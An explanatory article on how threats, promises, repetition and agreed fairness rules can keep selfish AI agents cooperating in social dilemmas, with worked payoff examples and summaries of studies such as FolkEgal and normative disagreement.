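# How promised rewards and threatened punishments keep self-interested AI agents cooperating

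## Why self-interested agents need a reason to cooperate

People and companies now hand decisions to AI agents, programs that pursue an owner's goals with little supervision. These agents increasingly meet agents that work for other owners, whose interests often overlap but don't coincide. This can create what game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call a *social dilemma*. Each agent gains by defecting, at least when the others cooperate, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. One way to get cooperation anyway is for the agents to reward those that keep to the agreed behaviour and punish those that don't, so that cooperating serves each agent's own interest.

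Two firms, A and B, share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that books time on it. An agent cooperates by keeping to its quota and defects by overbooking. When an agent overbooks, its firm gains 1 unit and the other firm loses 2 units from delayed jobs. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

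This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same payoffs to test language-model agents. If A expects B to cooperate, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If A expects B to defect, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A 1 more either way, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. B is in the same position, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs and there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

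An agent's *policy* is its complete rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Game theorists call this a "strategy". In a single round there is nothing to observe, so a policy is an action, or a probability for each action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

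### Changing the goals or changing the consequences

One response is to build agents that value each other's payoffs. Suppose A counts every unit that B receives as worth *w* units of its own. Cooperating lowers A's own payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, whatever B does, so A cooperates if 2*w* is greater than 1, meaning that it values B's payoff more than half as much as its own. This works without memory or monitoring, even if the two never interact again. Developers attempt this with language models by prompting them to adopt a prosocial persona or by fine-tuning them towards moral decisions.

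But Tewolde and colleagues point out that this depends on every owner or model provider choosing to do it. Some would decline because, as the table shows, a selfish B that meets a caring A gets 3 and leaves A's owner with 0. Tewolde and colleagues also recall an old finding that learning agents trained separately on their own payoffs in single-round dilemmas tend to drift towards defection.

The alternative is to leave agents' goals selfish and change what happens to them after they act. Tewolde and colleagues call this approach "morality-agnostic" and set two conditions on it. Every agent must remain free to act as it could in the original game, and the arrangement may not add payoff to the system, such as an outside bonus for good behaviour. The incentive therefore has to come from how the agents treat one another. A policy or rule is *incentive-compatible* when following it is each agent's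 best choice. "Always keep to your quota" is not incentive-compatible in a single round, since an agent gains 1 by ignoring it.

An owner could use both methods. But the payoffs in the table are meant to include everything an agent already cares about, so an agent with *w* above one half would have a different table and no dilemma. Incentives matter for agents that remain selfish after any such training, or whose training nobody can check. Unlike real concern for others, however, incentives stop working wherever a defection goes unseen or has no consequences.

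### What memory makes possible

The simplest way to give agents' choices consequences is to repeat the game. In a *repeated game*, the agents play the same game, called the *stage game*, repeatedly and can remember earlier rounds. Here, the firms share the cluster every week. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one, or equivalently the chance that there is a next round. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 2 every week is worth 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + … = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Multiplying the sum by 1 − δ gives the average per round, which is 2 in this case.

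Repeating the game does not by itself give the agents a reason to cooperate. Suppose B has no memory and cooperates with some fixed probability each week. Then nothing A does this week affects what B does next week, so A does 1 better by defecting every week, just as in a single round. The same goes for B if A has no memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the general result that when all policies ignore the history, in every equilibrium the agents play an equilibrium of the stage game in each round.

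One bit of memory is enough to get out of this. Let each agent keep track of whether anyone has defected so far, cooperate while the answer is no, and defect for ever once it is yes. This policy is *grim trigger*, the harshest of the *trigger strategies*, which cooperate until they observe a defection and then punish. Against a partner on grim trigger with δ = 0.8, A's choice looks like this:

- If A cooperates every week, it earns 2 a week, worth 10 in total.
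- If A defects now, it earns 3 this week and at most 1 in every later week, worth 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

So A keeps to its quota, though it still cares only about its own payoff. If A were impatient enough, it would not keep to it. When both agents are this patient, "cooperate until somebody defects" is incentive-compatible, unlike "always cooperate". *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action, also needs only one bit of memory.

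A neural network that sees only the current round and keeps no record of past ones can't represent grim trigger, so an experiment that compares it with a network that has memory is comparing which strategies the two can represent. Garrido-Merchán argues that a reported cooperation rate in a repeated dilemma reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm.

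The agents must also not know which round is the last. If they do, both treat it as a single-round game and defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that cooperation can still survive for most of a long game with a known end if each agent thinks there is even a small chance that its partner follows the trigger rule regardless of payoff.

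Real tasks seldom repeat exactly. In a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, the agents' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state of the game. The two firms would be playing a Markov game if overbooking wore out the cluster and lowered every payoff the following week. The standard example is the special case with a single state. Any repeated game can also be turned into a Markov game by treating its history as the state. This translation is exact, but the number of histories grows exponentially, so it gives no usable algorithm unless the policies need only a short summary of the history. For example, grim trigger depends only on whether anybody has defected, so it needs two states.

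### Threats and promises

A *threat* is a commitment to make another agent worse off if it does not comply, and a *promise* is a commitment to make it better off if it does. An agent playing grim trigger threatens to defect forever if its partner defects, and promises to keep cooperating as long as its partner does. Without the promise, the partner would face punishment either way and have no reason to comply.

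The difference shows up in who pays. In the simplest case, where each agent sees exactly what the other did and neither makes mistakes, a threat that works is never carried out. Two agents on grim trigger earn 2 each in every round and the punishment costs them nothing. (With noisy observation, as Garrido-Merchán notes, a punishment rule must sometimes hit an innocent partner, and the threat starts to cost something even when it works.)

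If a promised payment gets an agent to cooperate, the agent that promised it has to pay. Suppose A binds itself, in a single round, to pay B 1.2 if B cooperates. If A cooperates, B now earns 3.2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If A defects, B earns 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. B therefore cooperates either way, and A owes the money. If A also cooperates, it keeps only 0.8, which is less than the 1 it had when both defected. A does better to defect and pay, which leaves it with 1.8 and B with 1.2. Both are better off than when both defected, but the payment gives A no reason to cooperate.

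Threats are easy to make but may be empty. The economist Robert Aumann gave an example in his Nobel prize lecture, *War and Peace* (Aumann, 2005). Each round, Rowena chooses between an even division, 10 for her and 10 for Colin, and a greedy one, 100 for her and 1 for him. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing. If Colin threatens to cancel every division after the first greedy one, a patient Rowena divides evenly, and the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. But if she is greedy anyway, Colin would give up 1 in every round by carrying out his threat, so he would do better to back down.

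A *subgame perfect equilibrium* rules this out. It is a Nash equilibrium that remains one after every possible history, including histories that should never occur, so agents would carry out its threats and promises. Colin's eternal punishment fails this test. Grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes it if the agents are patient enough. Once somebody has defected, both agents defect and each earns 1. An agent that went back to cooperating alone would earn 0, so defecting is each agent's best reply to the other's punishment.

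### The folk theorem

What threats of this kind can sustain is limited by each agent's *security value*, the most it can guarantee itself when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the standard example this is 1, because an agent that defects always gets at least 1, and a partner that defects can keep it from getting more. No equilibrium can give an agent less than its security value on average, since the agent could ignore the arrangement and guarantee itself that value instead.

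The *folk theorem* is the converse, and says that patient enough agents can sustain any feasible payoffs above their security values in equilibrium. A list of payoffs, one per agent, is feasible if the agents can reach it as an average over outcomes of the stage game. More exactly, for any feasible list (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) in which every *v*ᵢ is strictly greater than agent *i*'s security value, there is some δ* below 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each agent *i* receives *v*ᵢ on average per round.

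The result assumes that the agents observe one another's actions and the outcome of a shared random draw, which lets them mix outcomes in the right proportions. Without the draw, they can still come as close to the target as they like. With two agents, the security value equals the *minimax value*, the lowest payoff an agent's partner can force on it when the agent responds as well as it can. With three or more agents, Fudenberg and Maskin use the minimax value as the bound and also require that the feasible payoffs above it have as many dimensions as there are agents, so that the agents who punish can receive a reward that the culprit does not share. They show that some such condition is necessary with a game in which three agents always receive the same payoff. No subgame perfect equilibrium of that game has an average payoff below 1/4, although some lower payoffs are above the bound.

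The folk theorem got its name because game theorists in the 1950s knew a version for Nash equilibrium that nobody had published. In that version, everyone holds a deviator to its minimax value forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder punishment, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the stage game. This threat is believable for the same reason as grim trigger, but it supports only payoffs that give every agent more than the stage equilibrium does. This restriction excludes nothing in the standard example, where the stage equilibrium payoffs and the security values are both 1. In 1976, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved the subgame perfect version for agents that do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin extended it to agents that do.

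Aumann compared repetition to an enforcement mechanism that takes the place of a court, but repetition can enforce almost any arrangement, including very unequal ones. For example, both agents might cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds, while in the other 40 per cent A defects and B still cooperates, with the shared draw deciding which kind of round it is. A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If B ever refuses its part, both defect for ever. With δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because B gains 1 by refusing but then loses 0.2 in every later round, a loss worth 1.8 after discounting. As δ approaches 1, one agent can get nearly 2.5 while the other gets barely more than 1.

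Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, because against a partner that always defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1 in every round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation records, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but that unconditional defection by everyone remains subgame perfect under all four.

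The folk theorem therefore describes which outcomes agents could sustain, without predicting which one they will reach. Garrido-Merchán observes that reporting that two trained agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma conveys almost nothing, since this excludes only payoffs that are infeasible or below a security value. Unless a designer picks the equilibrium, it depends on how the agents learned and what they expected of each other at the start.

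## Choosing the outcome to sustain

By the folk theorem, threats could sustain many outcomes, so the designer has to pick one before working out the threats. This is easy in the standard example because the game is symmetric, and a rule that treats the two agents alike and wastes nothing gives each a payoff of 2.

The choice gets harder when the agents' situations differ. Suppose the two firms can share the cluster in two ways. A *block plan* lets A's long jobs run without interruption and gives A 5 a week and B 2. An *even plan* splits each day in half and gives each 3. An agent that overbooks while its partner keeps to a plan gets 1 more than it would under that plan, and the partner gets 0. If the agents follow different plans, their jobs collide and both get 0.

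| | B: block plan | B: even plan | B overbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: block plan** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **A: even plan** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A overbooks** | 6, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Overbooking is still the best reply to any action, and each agent's security value is still 1. Patient agents could use the threat of permanent overbooking to sustain the block plan, the even plan or a mixture of the two.

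### Three rules for choosing

Call an agent's payoff minus its security value its *gain*. The *utilitarian rule* picks the outcome with the largest total payoff. The *egalitarian rule* makes the smallest gain as large as possible. The *Nash bargaining rule*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the gains. Here they pick three different outcomes:

| | Payoffs to A and B | Total | Smaller gain | Product of gains |
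|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block plan every week | 5, 2 | **7** | 1 | 4 |
| Alternate between the plans | 4, 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Even plan every week | 3, 3 | 6 | **2** | 4 |

None of these rules is obviously wrong. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares their properties. All three are impartial, meaning swapping the agents' names changes nothing, and all three pick a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. These two properties already exclude many outcomes. For example, payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11) may both be Pareto-optimal equilibria, but no impartial rule would pick (1, 11) over (15, 10).

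The utilitarian and egalitarian rules compare A's units with B's, so their results depend on how each owner measures success. Suppose B's firm starts counting in units half the size, which doubles its numbers. The gains become (4, 2) under the block plan and (2, 4) under the even plan. The egalitarian rule now favours alternating, and the utilitarian rule ranks the plans equally, although nothing about the cluster has changed. The Nash rule still picks alternating, but under this rule, improving the available outcomes can leave one of the agents worse off. A fourth rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky, gives each agent the same share of the best gain it could have got. It avoids both problems, but adding an option that nobody takes can change which of the other options it picks.

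The utilitarian rule also ignores security values, which is a problem for a designer who relies on threats. If the block plan gave A 7 and B 0.5, it would have the largest total, but no threat could sustain it. The designer must therefore choose the largest total among the outcomes that give each agent more than its security value.

### Computing a fair outcome and its threats

In a real Markov game nobody hands the designer a table of outcomes. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, give an algorithm called FolkEgal that computes the egalitarian outcome for two players, together with the threats that sustain it. In their setting, one round is a whole Markov game. The agents return to the starting state after each round and play again without end, and each cares about its average payoff per round. Even the simplest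 policies are too numerous to list, since their number grows exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm searches over payoffs instead:

1. **Find the security values.** Pretend that B only wants to keep A's payoff down. The game is then zero-sum (whatever one agent gains, the other loses), and standard methods can solve it. The solution contains A's security value, a defensive policy that guarantees it, and an *attack policy* with which B can hold A down to it. Solving the same problem with the roles swapped gives B's security value and A's attack policy.
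2. **Find each agent's favourite joint plan.** Pretend that one planner controls both agents and only wants A's payoff to be high, then do the same for B. With a single planner, each of these is an ordinary planning problem, known as a Markov decision process.
3. **Search between the two plans.** If an agent's favourite plan still gives it the smaller gain, that plan is the egalitarian outcome. Otherwise, find the weights on the two payoffs at which the plans score the same, and solve the joint planning problem for those weights. If the solution scores higher, it replaces the plan that leans the same way, and the search repeats. If it doesn't, alternate between the two current plans in the proportion that makes the gains equal.
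4. **Attach the threats.** Each agent plays a trigger strategy that follows the joint plan and punishes with its attack policy. (If the smaller gain is practically zero, there is nothing to share, and both agents play their defensive policies.)

In the cluster example, A's favourite outcome is to overbook while B keeps to the block plan, which gives gains of 5 for A and −1 for B. B's favourite is to overbook while A keeps to the even plan, which gives −1 for A and 3 for B. These two outcomes score the same when A's gain has weight 0.4 and B's has 0.6. At those weights the block plan scores best, with gains of 4 for A and 1 for B, so it replaces A's favourite. The next weights are 2/7 and 5/7, at which the even plan scores best, with gains of 2 each. The algorithm searches once more, finds nothing better, and returns the even plan with permanent overbooking as the threat.

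FolkEgal runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and of the accuracy the designer asks for. Each planning problem takes polynomial time, so the total depends on how many of them the search has to solve. On a plot of A's gain against B's, the two current plans are corners of a triangle that contains every payoff still worth searching. Each new plan cuts the triangle's area at least in half. The current mixture of plans falls short of the egalitarian outcome by at most the square root of twice the area. If payoffs go up to 100, the area starts at 10,000 or less, so solving 15 planning problems brings the smaller gain within 1 unit of its highest possible value, and solving 21 brings it within 0.1.

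Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the FolkEgal algorithm on five small grid games. Two agents move at the same time, each trying to reach a goal worth 100. Each move reduces an agent's score by 1 (or 10 in the asymmetric game). The round ends when either agent arrives, though both score if they arrive together. After every step, the round also has a 5 per cent chance of ending early. They compared FolkEgal with a minimax method, in which each agent plays defensively, and a correlated-equilibrium method, which coordinates the agents' moves in each state so that neither would gain by deviating.

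| Game | Minimax | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma grid, each agent can head for a shared goal two steps away or its own goal three steps away. If both head for the shared goal, each has an even chance of getting in first. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both agents to their own goals, but it found a slightly better plan in which one agent walks to the shared goal and waits outside until the other is about to arrive, and they swap roles every round. In Chicken, where both agents want the central path, the correlated-equilibrium method always gives the path to the same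 agent. FolkEgal makes the agent that takes the path wait beside the goal for the other, which lowers its own payoff by about 5 and raises the other's by about 40. In the asymmetric game, FolkEgal mostly redistributes payoffs, and the total barely changes (74.4 against 74.2). To make the payoffs equal, the second agent steps aside in about one round in ten, losing 10 so that the first can earn 85.

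The large gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the value of memory more than that of the egalitarian rule, because the methods FolkEgal beat there plan within a single round. The Chicken and Compromise results are better evidence for the rule itself. In both games the correlated-equilibrium method did find a cooperative solution, but its total payoff was lower and less equally divided than FolkEgal's.

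FolkEgal reaches a Nash equilibrium of the long-run average payoff. An average over endless rounds ignores any loss that eventually stops, so a designer can't learn from the result how patient the agents have to be. The result also doesn't establish whether an agent would carry out an attack that hurts itself too. The method is limited to two players, since finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more is generally hard.

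### Two designers, two fair outcomes

FolkEgal computes both agents' policies at once, but in practice A and B may have different designers who never communicate. Suppose A's designer uses the utilitarian rule, B's designer uses the egalitarian rule, and each builds a grim trigger policy around the plan that rule selects. In the first week A follows the block plan and B follows the even plan, so their jobs collide and both get 0. Each agent has seen its partner depart from the plan it expected, so both overbook every week from then on.

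With δ = 0.9, each agent earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in total. If A had gone along with the even plan, both would have earned 30. If B had gone along with the block plan, A would have earned 50 and B 20. Each agent therefore earns far less than it would have by giving in, although neither tried to exploit the other and both designers could defend their choice.

Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. They show that it is a general problem for policies that form an equilibrium under their own rule. If A could earn more than 3 a week by running its block-plan policy against B's even-plan policy, A would have had a reason to leave the even plan, so the even plan would not have been an equilibrium. Neither agent can therefore do better in a mismatch than by accepting the other's rule, and it can do much worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that in repeated games with permanent punishments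 of this kind, both agents can end up with no more than their minimax values.

Stastny and colleagues also tested this with learning agents. One algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of welfare and another to punish, and switches to punishing when the partner departs from the welfare-maximising policy. The other, LOLA, has each agent account for how its actions change what its partner learns. It is not given a welfare measure. They trained pairs of agents together, then paired agents from separate training runs, as would happen if two companies deployed their systems independently.

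Two of the test games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, agents collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Agents trained in separate runs usually cooperated in both games. The other two games had several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents ranked differently. In these games, performance fell a little when separately trained agents followed the same rule, and a lot when they followed different rules.

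Tit-for-tat failed in different ways in the two harder games. In one, a simple matrix game, the agents earn (4, 1) if both choose one option, (2, 2) if both choose the other, and nothing if they mismatch. No agent can profit from a mismatch, so tit-for-tat didn't count it as defection, and the agents kept mismatching. In the other, a version of the Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. The other coin belongs to a single agent. A utilitarian pair always goes for the cooperation coin, while a pair that also dislikes inequality sometimes lets the less favoured agent take its own coin. Tit-for-tat agents in this game mistook a partner's use of the other rule for cheating and punished it.

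Stastny and colleagues scored these pairs on a scale where 0 is failed cooperation and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two rules. In the modified Coin Game, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95, but a utilitarian agent with an inequality-averse partner scored 0.12. Swapping the rules between the two positions raised the mixed pair's score to 0.92, probably because each agent then followed the rule that favoured its partner. Different rules are therefore harmful mainly when each agent follows the rule that favours it, which is the situation to expect if owners choose the rules.

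The LOLA results suggest that normative disagreement can arise even when nobody picks a rule. In the matrix game, different training runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. These are small games, though, and each agent knew its partner's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also discarded matrix-game runs in which utilitarian training produced the egalitarian outcome, so the results describe agents that had learned the rule their designers intended.

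### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

The obvious remedy is for the designers to agree on a rule before they train their agents. In a symmetric game the choice of rule hardly matters, because every impartial rule selects the same outcome, such as a shared coin toss between A's favourite outcome and B's. In the cluster example, A gets 5 under the utilitarian rule and 3 under the egalitarian one, while B gets 2 and 3. Each designer can work out which rule suits its own agent, so they end up disputing rules instead of plans. They would probably find it easier to agree on a rule for a whole class of future games, when neither knows which side its agent will be on.

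The designers also have to agree on the baseline from which they measure gains, because two designers who had both promised to be egalitarian could still clash if they used different ones. In the matrix game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the agents get 0 when they mismatch. If gains are measured from 0, the egalitarian rule selects (2, 2). But by randomising, the agents can guarantee themselves averages of 4/3 and 2/3. If gains are measured from those security values, the rule selects (4, 1) in two rounds out of nine and (2, 2) in the rest, for gains of 10/9 each.

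A language-model agent also may not follow the rule it has. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, a 2026 study of fairness in negotiations between language-model agents, agents aligned with a fairness framework did not consistently maximise that framework's measure. For example, an agent aligned with utilitarianism scored 5.170 on the utilitarian measure, lower than the 5.541 scored by an agent aligned with a framework that gives priority to the worst-off.

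Designers could instead let the agents negotiate the outcome. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests language-model agents on 160 bargaining tasks and finds that they reach agreement easily but seldom reach a good one. Claude's agreements came close to the largest available total 21.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 14.5 per cent of the time. For both models, only about 8 per cent of agreements were both efficient and reasonably even. Negotiation may well avoid the mutual punishment above, since the agents agree on something, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for having designers choose the outcome.

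### Accepting more than one rule

A designer who can't agree on a rule with the other side can build an agent that accepts several rules. Stastny and colleagues modified approximate Markov tit-for-tat to do this. The agent starts with one rule from a list. When its partner departs from that rule, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another rule on the list. If it does, the agent draws a rule from the list again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules.

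This worked well. In the matrix game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common. In the modified Coin Game, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent accepted both rules. Pairs in which both agents accepted both rules scored 0.91.

The trouble is that a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both rules ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Suppose each designer in the cluster example chooses between an agent that insists on its favourite plan and one that accepts either, and that two accepting agents settle on each plan half the time. Ignoring the first few weeks, the average payoffs are:

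| | B accepts either plan | B insists on the even plan |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts either plan** | 4, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| **A insists on the block plan** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each designer wants to insist if the other accepts, and to accept if the other insists. Accepting both rules therefore makes sense for a designer who expects the other to insist, and it never leaves the pair worse off than insisting would, but two accepting agents are not in equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a policy that does better against other rules than the limit described above must give its partner something to gain by deviating.

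It may also matter which side accommodates the other. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. When only one side had a fairness objective, the agreement rate differed by 28.89 percentage points depending on which side had it. Removing the agents' domain knowledge cut the difference to 15.56 points.

### Making a failed bargain cheaper

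If some bargains will fail whatever the designers do, the designers can try to make failure less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that both want the same desert. Each appoints a representative, who either sends an army to demand the desert or refrains. If both demand it, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, they get 1 each.

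Neither country knows how its representative will play, but they can agree to change the instructions. Both representatives must leave the army at home and send only the country's leader to make the demand. They must also treat a clash between two leaders as worth −3, although it harms nobody and really leaves each country with 1. The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. Whoever would have won the desert still wins it, but a harmless stand-off replaces any war. The instructions apply only if both countries give them, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

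The argument assumes that representatives ignore any action that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't depend on predicting which equilibrium they will choose or on a shared idea of fairness.

The designers in the cluster example could do something similar. They would let the agents choose between insisting and accepting. If both insisted, the agents would run a crude fallback schedule worth 1.5 each instead of overbooking forever. The agents must still choose as if failure were worth 1. In one equilibrium of the table above, each agent insists with probability 1/3, so they clash one time in nine, and A averages 3.67 and B 2.33. With the fallback, they clash just as often but lose less each time, so the averages rise to 3.72 and 2.39.

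The "as if" is essential because agents who valued the fallback at its true worth of 1.5 would have less to lose from failure and would insist more often, A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 2/5. They would clash one time in five, and their average payoffs would fall to 3.6 and 2.25. Softening the punishment without fixing how the agents bargain therefore makes both worse off in this equilibrium.

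An AI designer may be able to write such an instruction into an agent, but players who bargain for themselves can't decide to fear a harmless outcome. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for changes that work on the players' real payoffs. In one example, two players choose to dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player could also concede, which would give the first 8 and itself 0, but it never would because swerving is always better for it. Before they play, both choose tokens marked "dare" or "swerve" and commit to what they will do for each pair of tokens. If the first chooses "dare" and the second chooses "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Similar commitments turn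 −9 each into −2 each and 3 each into 4 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to choose "dare" or "swerve", and neither is ever worse off.

Payments between the players can produce a safe improvement only if there is unused surplus, which here comes from the concession. In the same game without the concession, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, so such payments can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider, who buys a right to payment in advance. When both tokens are "dare", the players commit to avoid the crash, keep only −9 each, and give the difference of 24 to the outsider. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, that right is worth 2/3, which the players share whatever happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 ×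 3 to 9 × 9 actions, and found that allowing payments made safe improvements from token games much more common and much larger.

Safe Pareto improvements don't make an unfair bargain fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the players end up at (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half. Both would do better on average with a guaranteed (3, 3), but no safe improvement gets them there, because the winner would get 3 instead of 4. This protection against losses also makes the approach acceptable to a player who expects to win.

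There can also be several safe improvements, each better for a different player, so the players again face the problem of choosing one. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can accept whichever one the other side proposes, since in many cases every candidate removes the worst outcome. That seems right for those cases, and the stakes are lower than in the original bargain. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments, which make safe improvements much more common, also tend to make it harder to agree on one.

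A player must also want to take part, and it may worry that its partner will demand more once failing to agree does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, suggests requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused to join. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit programs which can "renegotiate", replacing a failed bargain with an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center's research agenda, the paper gives conditions under which each agent prefers to join and none does worse than if it had given in completely. These conditions are hard to meet, because the agents have to commit at the same time, hold particular beliefs about partners that refuse, and be able to verify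 what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances.

Current language models are unlikely to arrive at safe Pareto improvements without help. The Center reports, from informal experience, that they mostly reason poorly about such improvements even after a lot of explanation. It is more concerned about timing, because an agent that has already irrevocably committed to punishing every departure from its own plan can no longer agree to a less harmful outcome if cooperation fails.

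## Making the punishment large enough and believable

After choosing an outcome, the designer needs a punishment that takes more from an agent than the agent gains by cheating. The other agents must also be willing to carry out that punishment.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent gains *g* by defecting for one round, and then loses ℓ in each of the *T* rounds of punishment that follow. The punishment starts a round later, so the agent discounts it. Cheating doesn't pay if

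*g* ≤ ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

The designer only has to check defections that last one round. If no agent can gain by leaving its policy for one round and then returning to it, whatever has happened before, then no agent can gain by leaving its policy in more than one round either.

In the standard example, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 1 (3 instead of 2) and then loses 1 in each round of mutual defection (1 instead of 2). Under grim trigger the punishment never ends, so the total discounted loss is δ/(1 − δ), which equals the gain when δ = 1/2. In general, grim trigger deters an agent if δ is at least *g*/(*g* + ℓ), where *g* is the gain from defecting and ℓ is the loss in each round of punishment.

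At δ = 0.8, a cheating agent loses 4 from permanent mutual defection, which is four times the 1 it gains by cheating. It loses only 0.8 from one round of mutual defection, which is too little to deter it, but two rounds are enough because it loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Shorter punishments work only on more patient agents. Three rounds deter cheating if δ is at least about 0.54, and two rounds if it is at least about 0.62. One round never deters cheating in this game, because agents always give a loss of 1 next round less weight than a gain of 1 now.

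The choice of outcome affects how patient the agents have to be. In the cluster example with two plans, either agent gains 1 by overbooking under either plan. Permanent overbooking then leaves each agent 2 a week worse off than under the even plan, so the even plan requires δ of at least 1/3. Compared with the block plan, it leaves A 4 a week worse off but B only 1. A would keep to the block plan at δ = 1/5, but B would not unless δ were at least 1/2, so the block plan requires δ of at least 1/2. When both agents are equally tempted, as they are here, the egalitarian rule has a practical advantage because it protects the agent with the least to lose from a breakdown.

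Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, but more harshly, because a cheat that goes back to cooperating gets 0 while its partner defects. In the standard example the cheat loses 2 in that round, so the threshold is 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. The two thresholds can differ under other payoffs. Garrido-Merchán uses a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being the only cooperator. Grim trigger still needs δ of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. It gains 2 from each defection and loses 3 in the next round, so tit-for-tat needs δ of at least 2/3.

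| Reply to a tit-for-tat partner | Value at δ = 0.6 | Value at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | **15.00** |
| Always defect | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | **7.81** | 13.89 |

A designer who checked only permanent defection would wrongly conclude that tit-for-tat deters cheating at δ = 0.6. Garrido-Merchán shows how to compute the best reply rather than guess it. A tit-for-tat partner will next do whatever the agent did last, so the agent faces a planning problem with two states, "partner will cooperate" and "partner will defect". A standard planning algorithm finds the best reply, which here is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. The same method works against any fixed policy with a finite memory, but not against a partner that is still learning.

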